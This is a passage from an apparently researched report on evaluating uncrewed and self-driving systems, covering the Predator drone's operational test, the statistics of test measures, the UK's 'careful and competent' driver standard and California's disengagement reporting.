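| Sorties of at least 20 hours | Preventive maintenance due every 19.4 hours on average |
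| Reliable communication through the aircraft's radios | Not achieved |
| Seven critical links to other systems | Three certified, four not made available for assessment |

The 60% figure is weaker than it looks, because it is barely above the 58% that one perfectly reliable aircraft could achieve alone. The Air Force had also developed the relief procedures solely for the test. They were confusing, and a commander banned them shortly afterwards.

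### Two verdicts on the same faults

DOT&E reported to Congress in September 2001 that the Predator was "not operationally effective or suitable as tested". The Air Force's testers found it effective, "but not without limitations and difficulties", and suitable despite persistent problems with reliability and maintenance.

DOT&E's *Mission Focused Evaluation* defines operational effectiveness as a system's overall ability to support a successful mission when typical operators use it in the intended environment. Suitability concerns whether a unit can keep the system working and use it alongside everything else the unit has. DOT&E found the Predator unsuitable because of its poor reliability and maintainability, awkward controls and unproven links to other systems.

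The two organisations agreed about the faults but disagreed about how much they mattered. DOT&E accepted that a Predator unit could carry out surveillance, reconnaissance and bomb damage assessment if neither the weather nor the enemy interfered. The faults hampered strike support, combat search and rescue, searches of wide areas and continuous coverage. The Predator therefore failed if a drone has to do every job in its requirements document, but passed if it only has to do enough of them to be worth having.

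A separate verdict for each job would have avoided much of the argument. DOT&E did something close to this in March 2009 for the Predator's larger successor, the MQ-9. It judged the aircraft effective in the "killer" role but said it could not assess the "hunter" role because engineers had not finished integrating the radar. A commander can act on separate verdicts much more easily than on a single "effective" or "not effective".

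### What commanders did with it

A watchdog group published the executive summary of the Predator report on 30 October 2001, while Predators were flying over Afghanistan. In response to reporters' questions the next day, defence officials argued that the Air Force had written the requirements after building the aircraft, that the test had used an old demonstration model, and that regional commanders were "begging for more Predators".

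The first argument explains why the Predator missed its targets, but the Air Force chose those targets knowing what the aircraft could do. The second argument contradicts DOT&E's account, in which the trial used the first Predator system fitted with all the improvements the Air Force had asked for after the demonstration, although the de-icing wings were a pre-production version.

The commanders' enthusiasm is better evidence of how well the Predator served its mission. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Little Predator That Could* (2002) describes staff officers watching live as a B-52 struck troops in Kosovo in 1999, when images from satellites and spy planes were typically days old. In Afghanistan, AC-130 gunship crews received Predator video on board and could study a target before they reached it. One Air Force general said of the test report, "That's very interesting, because it's working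 well with us."

These commanders were comparing the Predator with what they had before. Its 60 per cent coverage, about 14 hours a day, clearly failed the test's threshold of 18 hours, but 14 hours of live video was still a large improvement on an old photograph.

Commanders also changed what the aircraft was for. During the Kosovo war, Predator crews could only describe what they saw to the pilots of attacking aircraft. In April 1999 the Air Force ordered engineers to fit a laser designator within three weeks, according to the Mitchell Institute (2022), an air power think tank. A laser-guided bomb follows the light reflected from the target, so an error in the target's coordinates does not matter once the laser is on it. DOT&E later noted that the October 2000 test covered only the basic reconnaissance version. The test's finding about coordinates was accurate, but the fault mattered less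 for the laser-guided strikes that made the Predator famous.

The Predator's losses support the testers' findings. By the end of October 2001 the Air Force had received more than 60 Predators and lost 19. At least three crashed during the Afghan campaign, two of them because ice formed on the wings in cloud. The test had clearly warned of the weather problem. Commanders could tolerate such losses because nobody was aboard and an aircraft cost about $2.5 million, but the requirement to fly in ordinary weather still mattered.

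Field success is also a biased measure. DOT&E attributed the gap between its results and the Predator's reputation to units using the aircraft within its known limits. AccessWDUN, a news site, gives the example of keeping it on the ground unless the weather was perfect. If a unit flies on 60 days out of 100 and succeeds on 54 of them, it succeeds on 90% of the days it flies but only 54% of the days a commander might have wanted a mission. The test had to count days like the other 40 because the requirements covered them.

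The strongest criticism of the test is that nobody asked the people who would use the imagery, such as strike pilots and planners, whether it helped them. The testers had good evidence about what the aircraft could not do but little about how useful its video was, which was what the two sides disagreed about.

The verdict also came too late to affect the main purchase, because the Air Force had already bought its planned 12 systems. US investment in unmanned aircraft of all kinds rose from about $667 million in fiscal year 2001 to over $1.1 billion in 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). The list of faults would have been more useful than the verdict if the developers had acted on it sooner. Operational assessments since 1995 had identified many of the same faults.

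### Specifications and missions

The dispute is much older than the Predator. Acquisition Talk's *The problem of metric selection for operational testing* quotes a 1976 speech by Rear Admiral Robert Monroe, who ran the US Navy's operational tests. Monroe discussed a ship's gun whose specification called for ten rounds a minute. He did not much care whether it fired eight or twelve, but he wanted to know how many hits it scored per minute, how early they came and "who's afloat after the engagement is over".

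His other example was an air-to-ground missile with a required "mean time between failures" of 30 hours. Monroe did not know which hours to count, because they could be time under power on a workbench, time in the air or time on a parked aircraft during checks. Suppose a missile spends 100 hours switched on in the workshop and 20 hours in the air under an aircraft's wing, and fails four times, always in the air. Counting all 120 hours gives 30 hours between failures, which meets the requirement, but counting only the hours in the air gives five.

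In *Mission Effectiveness Methodology in Operational Testing*, a briefing from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, Lambrecht and Simpson (2015) explain that contractors need specifications they can build to and that others can easily verify. Training, tactics and a changing enemy don't fit that form, so requirements documents leave them out. A product can then meet every requirement and still be of no military use. Their example is a family of unattended ground sensors from an Army modernisation program called Future Combat Systems.

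Lambrecht and Simpson begin with the unit that has the equipment and ask who depends on its work. For the Gray Eagle, an Army drone descended from the Predator, they would measure four things about the reports that its company sends to a brigade:

- whether the report arrived while the person who asked for it could still act on it
- how far the reported position was from the target's true position
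- whether it contained enough detail to work out what the target consisted of
- whether it helped to answer the commander's questions

Only the second question resembles a line in a typical specification. The testers in October 2000 could not have answered the first or last question because they did not consult the people receiving the images.

Measures of mission success become less precise as the mission gets broader. Lambrecht and Simpson ask whether information from the Raven, a small drone that an infantry platoon carries, makes the mission more likely to succeed and reduces the platoon's casualties. They rate this case "difficult". A platoon with an excellent drone can still lose because its leader makes a mistake, so testers would need many comparable missions with and without the drone to isolate its effect.

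Specifications also protect both sides from having the standard changed after the results are in. Lambrecht and Simpson acknowledge the problem of defining mission success without "creating new requirements". Acquisition Talk proposes letting users try the equipment and then decide which tests to run, which goes much further than Monroe. This would stop designers from aiming at a fixed list of targets, but would make it hard to compare rival products or show that a failing mark was fair.

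The current guidance from the test office (DOT&E), *Quantitative Mission-focused Measures*, tells testers to choose a small number of mission measures as planning begins and to give an explicit formula wherever the requirement is unclear. These measures can differ from those in the requirements document, which are often insufficient. Good scores should correspond to what people want in operation, and a measure should not encourage unrealistic tactics. The Predator's 75% threshold encouraged such tactics, since crews tried to meet it with a procedure that existed only for the test.

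DOT&E was already moving in this direction in 2001. In the introduction to the annual report in which it failed the Predator, its director, Thomas Christie, called for reporting in a mission context "as opposed to specification compliance". The Predator verdict still rested primarily on the requirements document. That document described missions as well as technical figures, so the verdict considered both, but the missions were those planners had imagined in 1997.

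By 2012, DOT&E was more clearly separating how well a unit operated its drones from how well it supported combat units. After a trial held partly at the Army's National Training Center, it concluded that a Gray Eagle unit was effective at operating its drones and had the *potential* to support combat units effectively. The Army still had to develop the tactics and training to make use of the drones.

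### Why pass/fail measures need more trials

A test that records only success or failure needs many more trials than one that records a quantity, such as distance or time. In the Predator's first missile trials, in 2001, the Air Force fired 16 Hellfire missiles at old tanks. Twelve hit, three landed just behind the tank and one missed by miles, but a record of only hits and misses would count the last four as the same result.

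As a pass/fail result this is a 75% hit rate, but with only 16 shots the true rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 91%, at 90% confidence. Larger tests narrow the range slowly. Figures in a conference briefing from NDIA (2012), a US defence industry association, correspond to the following margins of error for a system that succeeds 80% of the time:

| Number of trials | Margin of error (90% confidence) |
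|---|---|
| 50 | 9.3 percentage points either way |
| 100 | 6.6 |
| 500 | 2.9 |

The hit rate counts all four misses alike, but the miss distances suggest two problems that need different repairs. Officials found that some missiles struck about 12 ft behind the tank because laser light was reflecting off the ground there. They attributed the distant miss to a faulty missile.

Measuring a quantity also makes it easier to compare conditions. Suppose a drone has to detect vehicles from at least 8 km away. In clear air it detects them at 10 km on average, and in haze at 9 km, with a standard deviation of 1 km in both cases. If the distances follow a bell curve, it passes 97.7% of the time in clear air and 84.1% in haze. Testers want an 80% chance of noticing that haze makes a difference, and will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. The standard values for those two risks are 0.84 and 1.96, which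 add up to 2.8. The approximate number of flights needed in each kind of weather is:

- **Recording the distance:** 2 × 2.8² × (standard deviation ÷ difference in means)² = 2 × 7.84 × 1 = 15.7, or 16 flights
- **Recording pass or fail:** 2.8² × (0.977 × 0.023 + 0.841 × 0.159) ÷ (0.977 − 0.841)² = 66.2, or 67 flights

The whole test takes 32 flights if the testers record detection distances and 134 if they record only passes and failures. Pass/fail scoring requires more flights because it counts a detection at 8.1 km the same as one at 11 km.

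DOT&E therefore wants testers to look for a related continuous measure even where the requirement is a probability. The NDIA briefing gives the example of a chemical detector that must detect an agent within one minute more than 85% of the time. Testers can record the time until detection instead. If a trial ends without a detection, they still know detection would have taken longer than the trial. Statisticians call such a result censored, and *Censored Data Analysis* (Lillard, 2013) presents the analysis of such results as a way to get more information from each test.

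The saving depends on assumptions about the data. If the distant Hellfire miss was one mile, the average miss over all 16 shots would be about 330 ft, even though no shot missed by close to that distance. Testers would do better to count broken missiles separately and analyse the distances for the rest. Testers who use a bell curve to estimate a very high pass rate also rely on the shape of its tail, where they have the fewest observations.

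### When the aircraft makes its own decisions

The Predator's testers could assume that a trained pilot would deal sensibly with most situations they had not tried, but they could not assume the same of software. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues argue in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (2018) that autonomous software faces too many combinations of inputs, memory and circumstances to test them all. Random sampling does not solve the problem, because nobody knows how often each combination will occur in service. Mission results alone therefore cannot show that the software's decisions are dependable.

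Sparrow and colleagues divide decision-making into perceiving, reasoning and selecting an action. In one of their examples, a radar system is supposed to alert its operator to threats, but the operator keeps missing one type. The radar may not detect it, or the software may misclassify it, wrongly classify an alert as unnecessary, or select a poor way of giving one. The operator may also overlook the alert. The mission result is the same in every case. To find the cause, testers need records of what happened inside the software, much like the "test ports" that DARPA wants for scoring ethical conduct.

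Successes need the same scrutiny. Tate (2019) writes in *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?* that testers should care about "the right behavior for the right reasons" because the reasons carry over to situations that nobody has tested. He cites a neural network that steered a car by relying on features that mark where the road is not, while almost ignoring the road surface. A tester who knows this can look for places where those features are missing, a check that a record of successful drives would not suggest.

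Tate proposes that testers assemble an assurance case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is dependable enough for particular conditions. Like test ports, an assurance case requires access to the software. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) reports that companies have already denied testers that access for several systems by claiming the software is proprietary.

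Porter and colleagues also suggest certifying difficult systems one capability at a time, much as hospitals supervise newly qualified doctors. A system trains in all its skills, but at first the military certifies and fields only the least risky one, under supervision. While it does that job, it records what it would have done with the riskier skills. If the records show that it would have acted safely and competently, testers certify the next skill and reduce supervision. A reconnaissance drone might begin by flying to and from its area, then search for vehicles, and later recommend targets.

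This kind of task-based certification would have suited the Predator, which did some jobs well and others badly. Records of what a system would have done are less convincing for long sequences of decisions. If the software would have turned left but the human pilot turned right, everything recorded afterward follows from the pilot's choice. Testers can judge the left turn itself but not where it would have led, so they still need simulation or live trials.

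Testers also need a standard for "safe competence". Human performance is an obvious candidate, but it may differ between remote pilots and pilots in a cockpit. Officials attributed many of the Predator's losses to operator error, especially on landing, when the pilot had only a forward-facing camera to judge height and attitude. Landing software that beat those pilots might still be worse than a pilot in a cockpit. Comparing rates of rare accidents also takes a great deal of flying. If human pilots crash once in 1,000 landings, testers need to see the software make about 3,000 landings without a crash before they can be 95% confident that it is better.

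Testers now face this problem with combat aircraft. General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, prototypes of uncrewed jets that the US Air Force wants to fly alongside crewed fighters, made their first flights in August and October 2025. A first flight tests the airframe and flight controls but provides very little evidence about tactical decisions. Tate argues that software working with people in real time is harder to assure than a fully autonomous system, because testers have to examine how the people and the machine work together as well as the machine itself. Testers could fly the same missions with and without the uncrewed jets and compare targets found and aircraft lost. If supervising the jets distracted the fighter pilots enough that more of the pilots were shot down, the formation would be worse off even though every uncrewed jet had passed its own tests.

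## Britain's "careful and competent" standard for self-driving vehicles

Anyone who compares a machine with a human operator has to decide which human to compare it with. In Great Britain, the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Act leaves the definition of such a driver to these principles, which are set out in a document called the statement of safety principles. Ministers cannot authorise any self-driving vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved the statement. The government published a draft of it in June 2026.

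### The self-driving test

A vehicle passes the Act's "self-driving test" if its makers intend one of its features to drive it autonomously, and the feature can do so safely and legally. The Act defines each of these words:

- **Autonomously:** the vehicle's own equipment controls it, and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to step in immediately.
- **Safely:** it travels to "an acceptably safe standard".
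- **Legally:** it travels with "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction".

Wilson (2026), in *UK Automated Vehicles Bill and Autonomous Taxi*, reports that Wayve and Uber have launched a supervised taxi service in London. If the supervisor is watching the road and ready to take over, the taxi does not count as travelling autonomously under the Act, even if the supervisor rarely touches the controls.

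The test applies to particular places and circumstances, which the authorisation has to specify. The same car could pass on a motorway in daylight and fail on a country lane at night.

Neither definition sets a threshold for "acceptably". The transport secretary must have "particular regard" to the statement of safety principles when assessing safety, but there is no equivalent document for legality. A vehicle with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic rules will still break one occasionally, yet ministers can suspend or withdraw its authorisation over a single infraction.

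The phrase "careful and competent" comes from the law on human driving. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) calls it the legal benchmark for human drivers. Courts apply it after the event, for instance to decide whether a careful driver would have overtaken a cyclist on a particular bend. The Act applies it in advance, so an assessor must judge how a vehicle would handle situations it has not yet encountered.

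### The Law Commissions' three standards

The Act followed a four-year review by the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in England and Wales and in Scotland. According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport's consultation on the draft principles, the Commissions considered three standards for self-driving vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause a fault accident, or safer overall than the average driver.

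The same vehicle can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose careful drivers cover 90 of every 100 miles in a town and crash once per million miles, while drunk, distracted and reckless drivers cover the other ten and crash 11 times per million. The average is two crashes per million miles. Software that crashes 1.5 times per million miles does better than the average driver but crashes 50% more often than the careful one. It might still meet the fault standard if other drivers cause all its crashes, perhaps by running into the back of it when it brakes for no good reason.

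Everyone who responded to the Law Commissions agreed that self-driving vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer. The Law Commissions therefore recommended leaving the choice to ministers. When the previous government proposed "competent and careful" in 2022, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

The Act allows a standard "equivalent to, or higher than" that of careful and competent drivers, and the 2026 draft uses "equivalent". The department argues that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that a higher standard would add to international requirements and delay vehicles that could save lives.

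Some evidence suggests that the public wants vehicles to be safer than the standard requires. *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, a survey by the consultancy DG Cities, found that 36.8% of respondents were willing to use a vehicle as safe as a competent and careful driver. This rose to 56.5% for a slightly safer vehicle and about three-quarters for a much safer one. The vehicles were hypothetical, and respondents had to guess how safe a careful driver is. Their answers are better evidence of demand for the vehicles than of the right level of risk, because the risk also affects people who never ride in one.

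### Five themes and ten principles

In summer 2025 the government asked for evidence on what careful and competent driving involves. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) summarises the 80 responses, 65 of which came from organisations. The organisations included 11 safety and road-user groups and seven vehicle developers or manufacturers, but no disability groups.

Most respondents described behaviour. The department sorted their answers and those from its public research into five themes: vehicle control, hazards, traffic rules, interaction with other road users, and adaptability to road conditions. It then wrote ten principles. The table gives a shortened version of each, with the theme or other source it fits best.

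| Principle | Theme or other source |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow traffic laws and the Highway Code | Traffic rules |
| 2. Keep control of the vehicle at all times | Vehicle control |
| 3. Predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively | Hazards |
| 4. Adapt to road and weather conditions | Adaptability |
| 5. Behave predictably | Interaction |
| 6. Improve road safety for all | The Act's aim of safer roads, and fairness between road users |
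| 7. Interact safely with all road users, especially those most at risk | Interaction |
| 8. Interact safely with emergency services | Interaction |
| 9. Drive autonomously only within design limits | Specific to automated vehicles |
| 10. Take account of the territory where the vehicle will operate | Specific to automated vehicles |

The sixth principle, that self-driving vehicles should improve road safety in Great Britain, describes an outcome that an examiner cannot assess by watching one car on a test route. Under the same principle, vehicles should also avoid a "disproportionate" increase in risk to any group. The consultation's wording is stricter, because it rules out overall improvement at the expense of any group's safety. A small increase in risk to cyclists would not meet that standard, but it might not be disproportionate.

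The tenth principle comes closest to defining the careful driver. If developers compare a vehicle with human drivers, those drivers should be representative of British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who follow traffic rules. This does not exclude inexperienced drivers.

The transport secretary has to consider all ten principles, but the draft doesn't weight them or set pass marks. It also leaves cyber security, explainability and the handover of control to a person in the vehicle to other parts of the regulations. A car could therefore satisfy every principle and still hand over control badly, although other rules should cover this.

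### What 84 people thought the phrase meant

Researchers held six workshops in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk for the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), with separate groups for drivers and non-drivers. Participants said "careful and competent" drivers anticipate hazards, show consideration, obey the rules and adjust to conditions. They did not readily connect the phrase with casualty statistics, and the researchers recommended basing the safety principles on behaviour.

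The share of those surveyed who thought the benchmark was reasonable for automated vehicles rose from 37.9% before the workshops to 72.6% afterwards. The rise depended partly on how the researchers explained the benchmark. They showed participants a graph that placed the careful and competent driver well above the average one. Without that explanation, people had very different ideas of the standard. In Stirling, one non-driver wanted vehicles to be better than the top 5% of drivers, while another thought half of all drivers were already careful and competent.

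The researchers concluded that the criteria should make clear that the benchmark means only "the very best drivers". The consultation describes the benchmark only as higher than average, so the 72.6% may have endorsed a stricter standard than the government has proposed.

Some of the qualities people wanted, such as common sense, intuition and experience, are hard to test. One Stirling driver pointed out that a 17-year-old who has just passed the driving test could be careful and competent, but would have dealt with far fewer situations than someone with 30 years on the road. Expectations also conflicted. Drivers in Norfolk wanted vehicles to cross road markings when a safe manoeuvre required it, while non-drivers there wanted them to follow the Highway Code exactly.

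Participants also judged driving by its results more than their own descriptions suggest. When the researchers presented a collision, participants rarely accepted any excuse and said a careful and competent driver would have avoided it. The researchers recommended measuring outcomes as well as behaviour, and this finding is a good reason to do so.

### Whether to set a numerical target

One respondent to the call for evidence and one workshop participant suggested a numerical standard. Vehicles might have to have a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, for example, or perform as well as the safest few per cent of them. The Department for Transport gives three main reasons for leaving such a target out:

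- **Too few miles.** Proof would take a great deal of driving, and no self-driving fleet operates at scale in Great Britain. The department cites Waymo's favourable US crash figures but cautions that they may not carry over to other companies or to Britain.
- **Uneven collision data.** Risk varies between types of road, and problems with some police forces' records make local comparisons unreliable.
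- **Late results.** Collisions happen after authorisation, so ministers could not know whether a vehicle had met the target when they decided whether to allow it.

The last point is a strong argument against using a collision target as an entry test, but a much weaker one against having any target, because the Act also requires ministers to assess the fleet's performance every year. They could set the target now, before any results are in, and specify the mileage at which it would take effect. The problem with collision data would remain, but ministers face it anyway because they must report on whether the vehicles are making roads safer.

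If a target counted collisions per mile, an operator could improve its score by keeping to wide, quiet roads, so the human collision rate used for comparison would have to come from the same roads. Many respondents also wanted operators to report near misses, which are more common than collisions and so give earlier warning. Several companies objected that near misses are not a useful measure, and another respondent noted that comparable data for human drivers usually do not exist.

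The department's reasons also apply only to collision figures. Testers can measure speed, following distance and reaction time on a track before a vehicle is authorised. One suggestion in the Department for Transport summary was that vehicles should react in under 1.6 seconds, the time courts reportedly consider reasonable for a human driver to perceive a hazard and respond. The draft sets no thresholds of this kind either.

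### Responding to a hazard proactively

Under the third principle, a vehicle should predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively, with "safe, timely and contextually appropriate action". An assessor might test this on a street with a 30 mph limit, where a parked van could hide a child. A careful driver would slow down before anyone appeared, but software that reacts faster might not need to.

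The table shows how far each would travel after a child stepped out. It assumes that the human takes 1.6 seconds to start braking, the software takes half a second, and both then brake at 7 metres per second squared on a dry road.

| Driver | Speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 30 mph | 21 m | 13 m | 34 m |
| Human | 20 mph | 14 m | 6 m | 20 m |
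| Software | 30 mph | 7 m | 13 m | 20 m |
| Software | 20 mph | 4 m | 6 m | 10 m |

The software at 30 mph stops in the same distance as the careful human at 20 mph, but it has not slowed down as a careful driver would. An assessor who scores stopping distance would pass it, while one who scores behaviour would probably fail it. The principle supports scoring behaviour, because "proactively" suggests acting before the child appears. The fourth row shows what the software could achieve if it also slowed down.

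The assessor still has to decide what counts as a hazard. If every parked van counts, the vehicle may crawl along most residential streets. The Norfolk non-drivers did not want overcautious reactions to things like birds, so the test also needs to penalise unnecessary braking. The assessor must also set the weather, the child's height and speed, the number of attempts and the pass mark. A complete success criterion might require the vehicle to pass the van at no more than 20 mph when it has detected children nearby, stop short of a child-sized dummy that emerges 15 metres ahead in all 100 runs, and stay above 15 mph in 95 of 100 runs when the street is empty.

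Those figures are invented, and another competent assessor could choose different ones. ITS UK, a transport technology association, makes a similar point about the whole draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). It supports the principles but wants clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements for them.

### From careful vehicles to safer roads

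The draft relies on the Department for Transport's stated inference that if a vehicle behaves as careful and competent drivers do, self-driving vehicles collectively will be as safe as those drivers, and road safety will improve overall.

It is reasonable to expect some benefit, because software does not drink or get tired, and the department cites a finding that human error contributed to 88% of recorded collisions in 2020. But that figure does not show how many of those collisions software would have avoided, or how many new ones it would cause.

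A driving test covers only a sample of the situations a vehicle will meet. The Predator's testers relied on trained pilots to cope with untested situations, but examiners cannot rely on software in the same way. Several respondents also said that automated vehicles might be consistently wrong in certain situations because they vary less than people.

Suppose a town has 10,000 equally busy junctions, and careful drivers make a dangerous mistake on one crossing in 10,000, with the mistakes scattered across all the junctions. A self-driving fleet could have the same error rate by handling 9,999 junctions perfectly and failing at the remaining one every time. If examiners tried 200 junctions at random, they would have a 2% chance of testing the one where it fails. Once the fleet was in service, every vehicle would make the mistake there until somebody noticed. But one software update could then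 fix every vehicle, which nobody can do for human drivers.

A vehicle can also drive carefully and still make other people drive worse, which a score of its own driving would not show. Some rural drivers in the workshops thought that rigid rule-following would frustrate the drivers behind, who might then do something unsafe.

Even if the fleet matched careful drivers, the total number of crashes might not fall. In the town where the average driver crashes twice per million miles and a careful one crashes once, 100 million miles of driving a year leads to 200 crashes. If self-driving vehicles that match careful drivers replace average drivers for 10 million of those miles, the total falls to 190. But if cheap rides also add 15 million miles of new travel in these vehicles, the total rises to 205, even though the rate per million miles has fallen from 2 to about 1.8.

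The Act requires the principles to aim for "better" road safety without specifying whether that means fewer crashes per mile or fewer crashes in total. The government's road safety strategy aims to cut the number of people killed or seriously injured by 65% by 2035. The town could be worse off by that measure.

The inference is therefore a reasonable hypothesis that only results can confirm. The annual reports could test part of it, but the comparison to careful drivers will be difficult because official statistics don't separate them from other drivers. One respondent questioned whether anyone could identify careful drivers.

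### The Dutch benchmark and the UN regulation

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering an approach to automated lane-keeping systems that defines a careful and competent driver more specifically, as one proficient enough to qualify for the training programme for Dutch driving examiners. Under this approach, assessors compare the system's behaviour with categories drawn from standards for human driving.

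The Dutch approach is easier to use than the British wording, since an authority can find people who meet the entry standard and watch them drive the same route. It also seems closer to what the workshop participants wanted, since several suggested a driving instructor or the advanced driving test as the benchmark. But admission to examiner training shows how well someone drives under observation and provides no crash rate, so the Dutch approach, like the British one, has to infer safety from behaviour.

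The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has also worked with the vehicle approval agency to adapt its examiners' framework into a set of competencies for automated vehicles. They will use it first to assess applications for commercial pilot services. TNO (2025), a Dutch research organisation, proposes going further by working out the numerical ranges that correspond to competent human driving. Testers could then report where any driver, human or artificial, needs to improve. For the parked van, this might produce a range of acceptable speeds, though software that reacted faster than people could safely drive outside it.

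The new UN regulation on automated driving systems requires a system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", nearly the same phrase that Britain uses. It also requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, have their test methods evaluated, monitor vehicles in service and present a safety case, which is similar to the assurance case that Tate proposes for military systems.

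"Careful and competent" remains open to interpretation. *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, from UNECE, the UN commission responsible for the regulation, treats it as a general concept. Under this guidance, manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the concept, and no approach is presumed better than another. One company could therefore use a mathematical model of a driver's reactions while another used real drivers, which would make their safety claims hard to compare.

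An earlier UN regulation for lane-keeping systems was more exact. Its assessment includes running mathematical models of human drivers through the same simulated traffic as the system, including a car cutting in, a car moving aside to reveal a slower one, and a car ahead braking suddenly. This method works much better on a motorway, where a few situations account for much of the danger, than it would for a taxi that must handle horses, hand signals and ambulances.

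The UN's vehicle standards forum approved the new rules in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The Secretary-General received the draft regulation on 28 July, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026), and it will count as adopted unless enough countries object within six months of the notice. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, a motoring federation, welcomes the rules but describes them as a beginning and warns against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

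### After the consultation closed

The British consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the government appears not to have published its response by early December. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), launched on 12 October with the press release *DfT v TfL* (2026), examines self-driving passenger services in the capital. Its criteria for consenting to these services include road danger, congestion, accessibility, passengers' personal safety and access for emergency services. A self-driving taxi service could meet all ten national principles and still worsen congestion in London.

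The next formal step is for ministers to lay a final statement before Parliament. PACTS, a transport safety council that held a discussion of the draft in July, says a consultation on the main regulations is also still to come. The government expects the full framework to be in place in the second half of 2027.

Both Houses must approve the first statement, but a revision takes effect 40 days after ministers lay it before Parliament unless either House votes against it. Ministers could use this procedure to add numerical thresholds once self-driving vehicles have driven enough miles in Britain to support them, or to loosen the principles if developers found them too demanding.

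## Counting disengagements and crashes of self-driving cars

Britain chose to judge self-driving vehicles by their behaviour partly because so few of them had driven there. In the United States, where driverless taxis have covered hundreds of millions of miles, people have judged the safety of self-driving cars with two numerical measures. For about ten years, California published how often each company's test cars dropped out of self-driving mode. More recently, researchers have compared the crash rates of driverless cars with those of human drivers. Most of that evidence concerns Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

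### What counted as a disengagement

California began licensing tests on public roads in 2014. Each company with a testing permit had to report its miles and its "disengagements" every year. Section 227.50 of the state's regulations defined a disengagement as switching off autonomous mode when the technology had detected a failure or when safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control.

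The second situation depends on judgement. If a driver brakes because the car seems slow to notice a cyclist, nobody knows what the car would have done next. Google, whose project later became Waymo, replayed such moments in simulation for its first report. It counted 341 disengagements in about 424,000 miles. Of these, 69 were takeovers for safety, and Google concluded that the car would have hit something in 13 of those 69. Another company could have justified counting every takeover, or only those 13.

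Apple's filing for 2018 shows how much the choice of which disengagements to count could matter. Its cars averaged about 1.1 miles per disengagement over the year, among the worst figures in the state. Partway through the year, Apple also began to count what it called "important" disengagements, and it recorded 28 in 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the old rule as covering any deactivation of autonomous mode, "including precautionary or routine interventions", but the rule's definition covered only deactivations due to failures or safety needs. A company that followed the department's description would have reported many more disengagements than one that followed the definition.

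### Why the ranking was unsound

News outlets divided each company's miles by its disengagements and published rankings of the results. In the reports for 2019, the Chinese company Baidu ranked first with 18,050 miles per disengagement, up from 206 the year before. Waymo had 13,219.

Baidu's figure came from only six disengagements in 108,300 miles, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly 8,300 to 49,000 miles per disengagement. Waymo had 110 disengagements in 1.45 million miles, and its interval of about 11,000 to 16,100 miles per disengagement lies within Baidu's. The data could not show which company had the lower rate, even if both had counted disengagements in the same way on the same roads.

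A company could change its figure by testing on different roads, even with the same software. Suppose a car disengages once every 500 miles downtown and once every 20,000 miles on a motorway. A company that tests only downtown will report 500 miles per disengagement, while one that does nine-tenths of its driving on the motorway and the rest downtown will report about 4,100. Engineers probably learn more from the harder downtown testing, but it makes the car look about eight times worse.

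Instructions to test drivers also affected the disengagement rate. A company that told its drivers to take over at the first doubt made its tests safer but its rate worse. It could improve the rate by telling drivers to wait longer, which regulators should not encourage.

The reports also covered only testing, so they excluded the miles Waymo drove as a commercial service. A car with no one in the driver's seat has no test driver to take over. Disengagement counts were therefore least useful for the cars closest to everyday use.

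Engineers could still use the filings to track their own company's progress if it kept its routes, drivers and definition of a disengagement constant. The public used the filings to compare companies, but the data could not support that comparison.

### What California collects instead

The California DMV at first planned to expand disengagement reporting. It published draft rules in April 2025, and the industry collectively opposed the expansion, arguing that other measures were more directly connected with safety. In December the department agreed to drop the reports. The DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* explains that companies wanted to avoid overreporting routine events unrelated to safety. The department adopted the final rules on 28 April 2026, according to Reuters' *California adopts new rules allowing manufacturers to test and deploy heavy-duty autonomous*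 (2026).

The closest replacement is the "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", which the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines as a malfunction that prevents the system "from reliably performing its portion of the dynamic driving task". A company reports one when a test driver takes over in response to such a malfunction, but not when the driver takes over only as a precaution.

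The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists other measures: hard braking, miles travelled and "immobilizations", in which a driverless vehicle gets stuck and needs a person to intervene. Companies must also give the state the crash reports they already send to the federal government. Since 1 July 2026, police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic rule have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026).

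This is a better set of measures, because several kinds of event are harder to manipulate than one and the miles travelled make it possible to calculate rates. But the new definition still leaves room for discretion, since someone has to decide whether a bad decision was a malfunction. Software that works as its designers intended can still do something dangerous, and a company could reasonably argue that this was not a system failure.

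The department also dropped a proposed requirement for companies to explain what caused each hard braking event and how they had fixed it, after companies objected to the work involved. They still have to report the number of events. Braking hard for a child and braking hard for a shadow now produce similar entries, although the department can ask for details of a particular incident.

### Building a human benchmark

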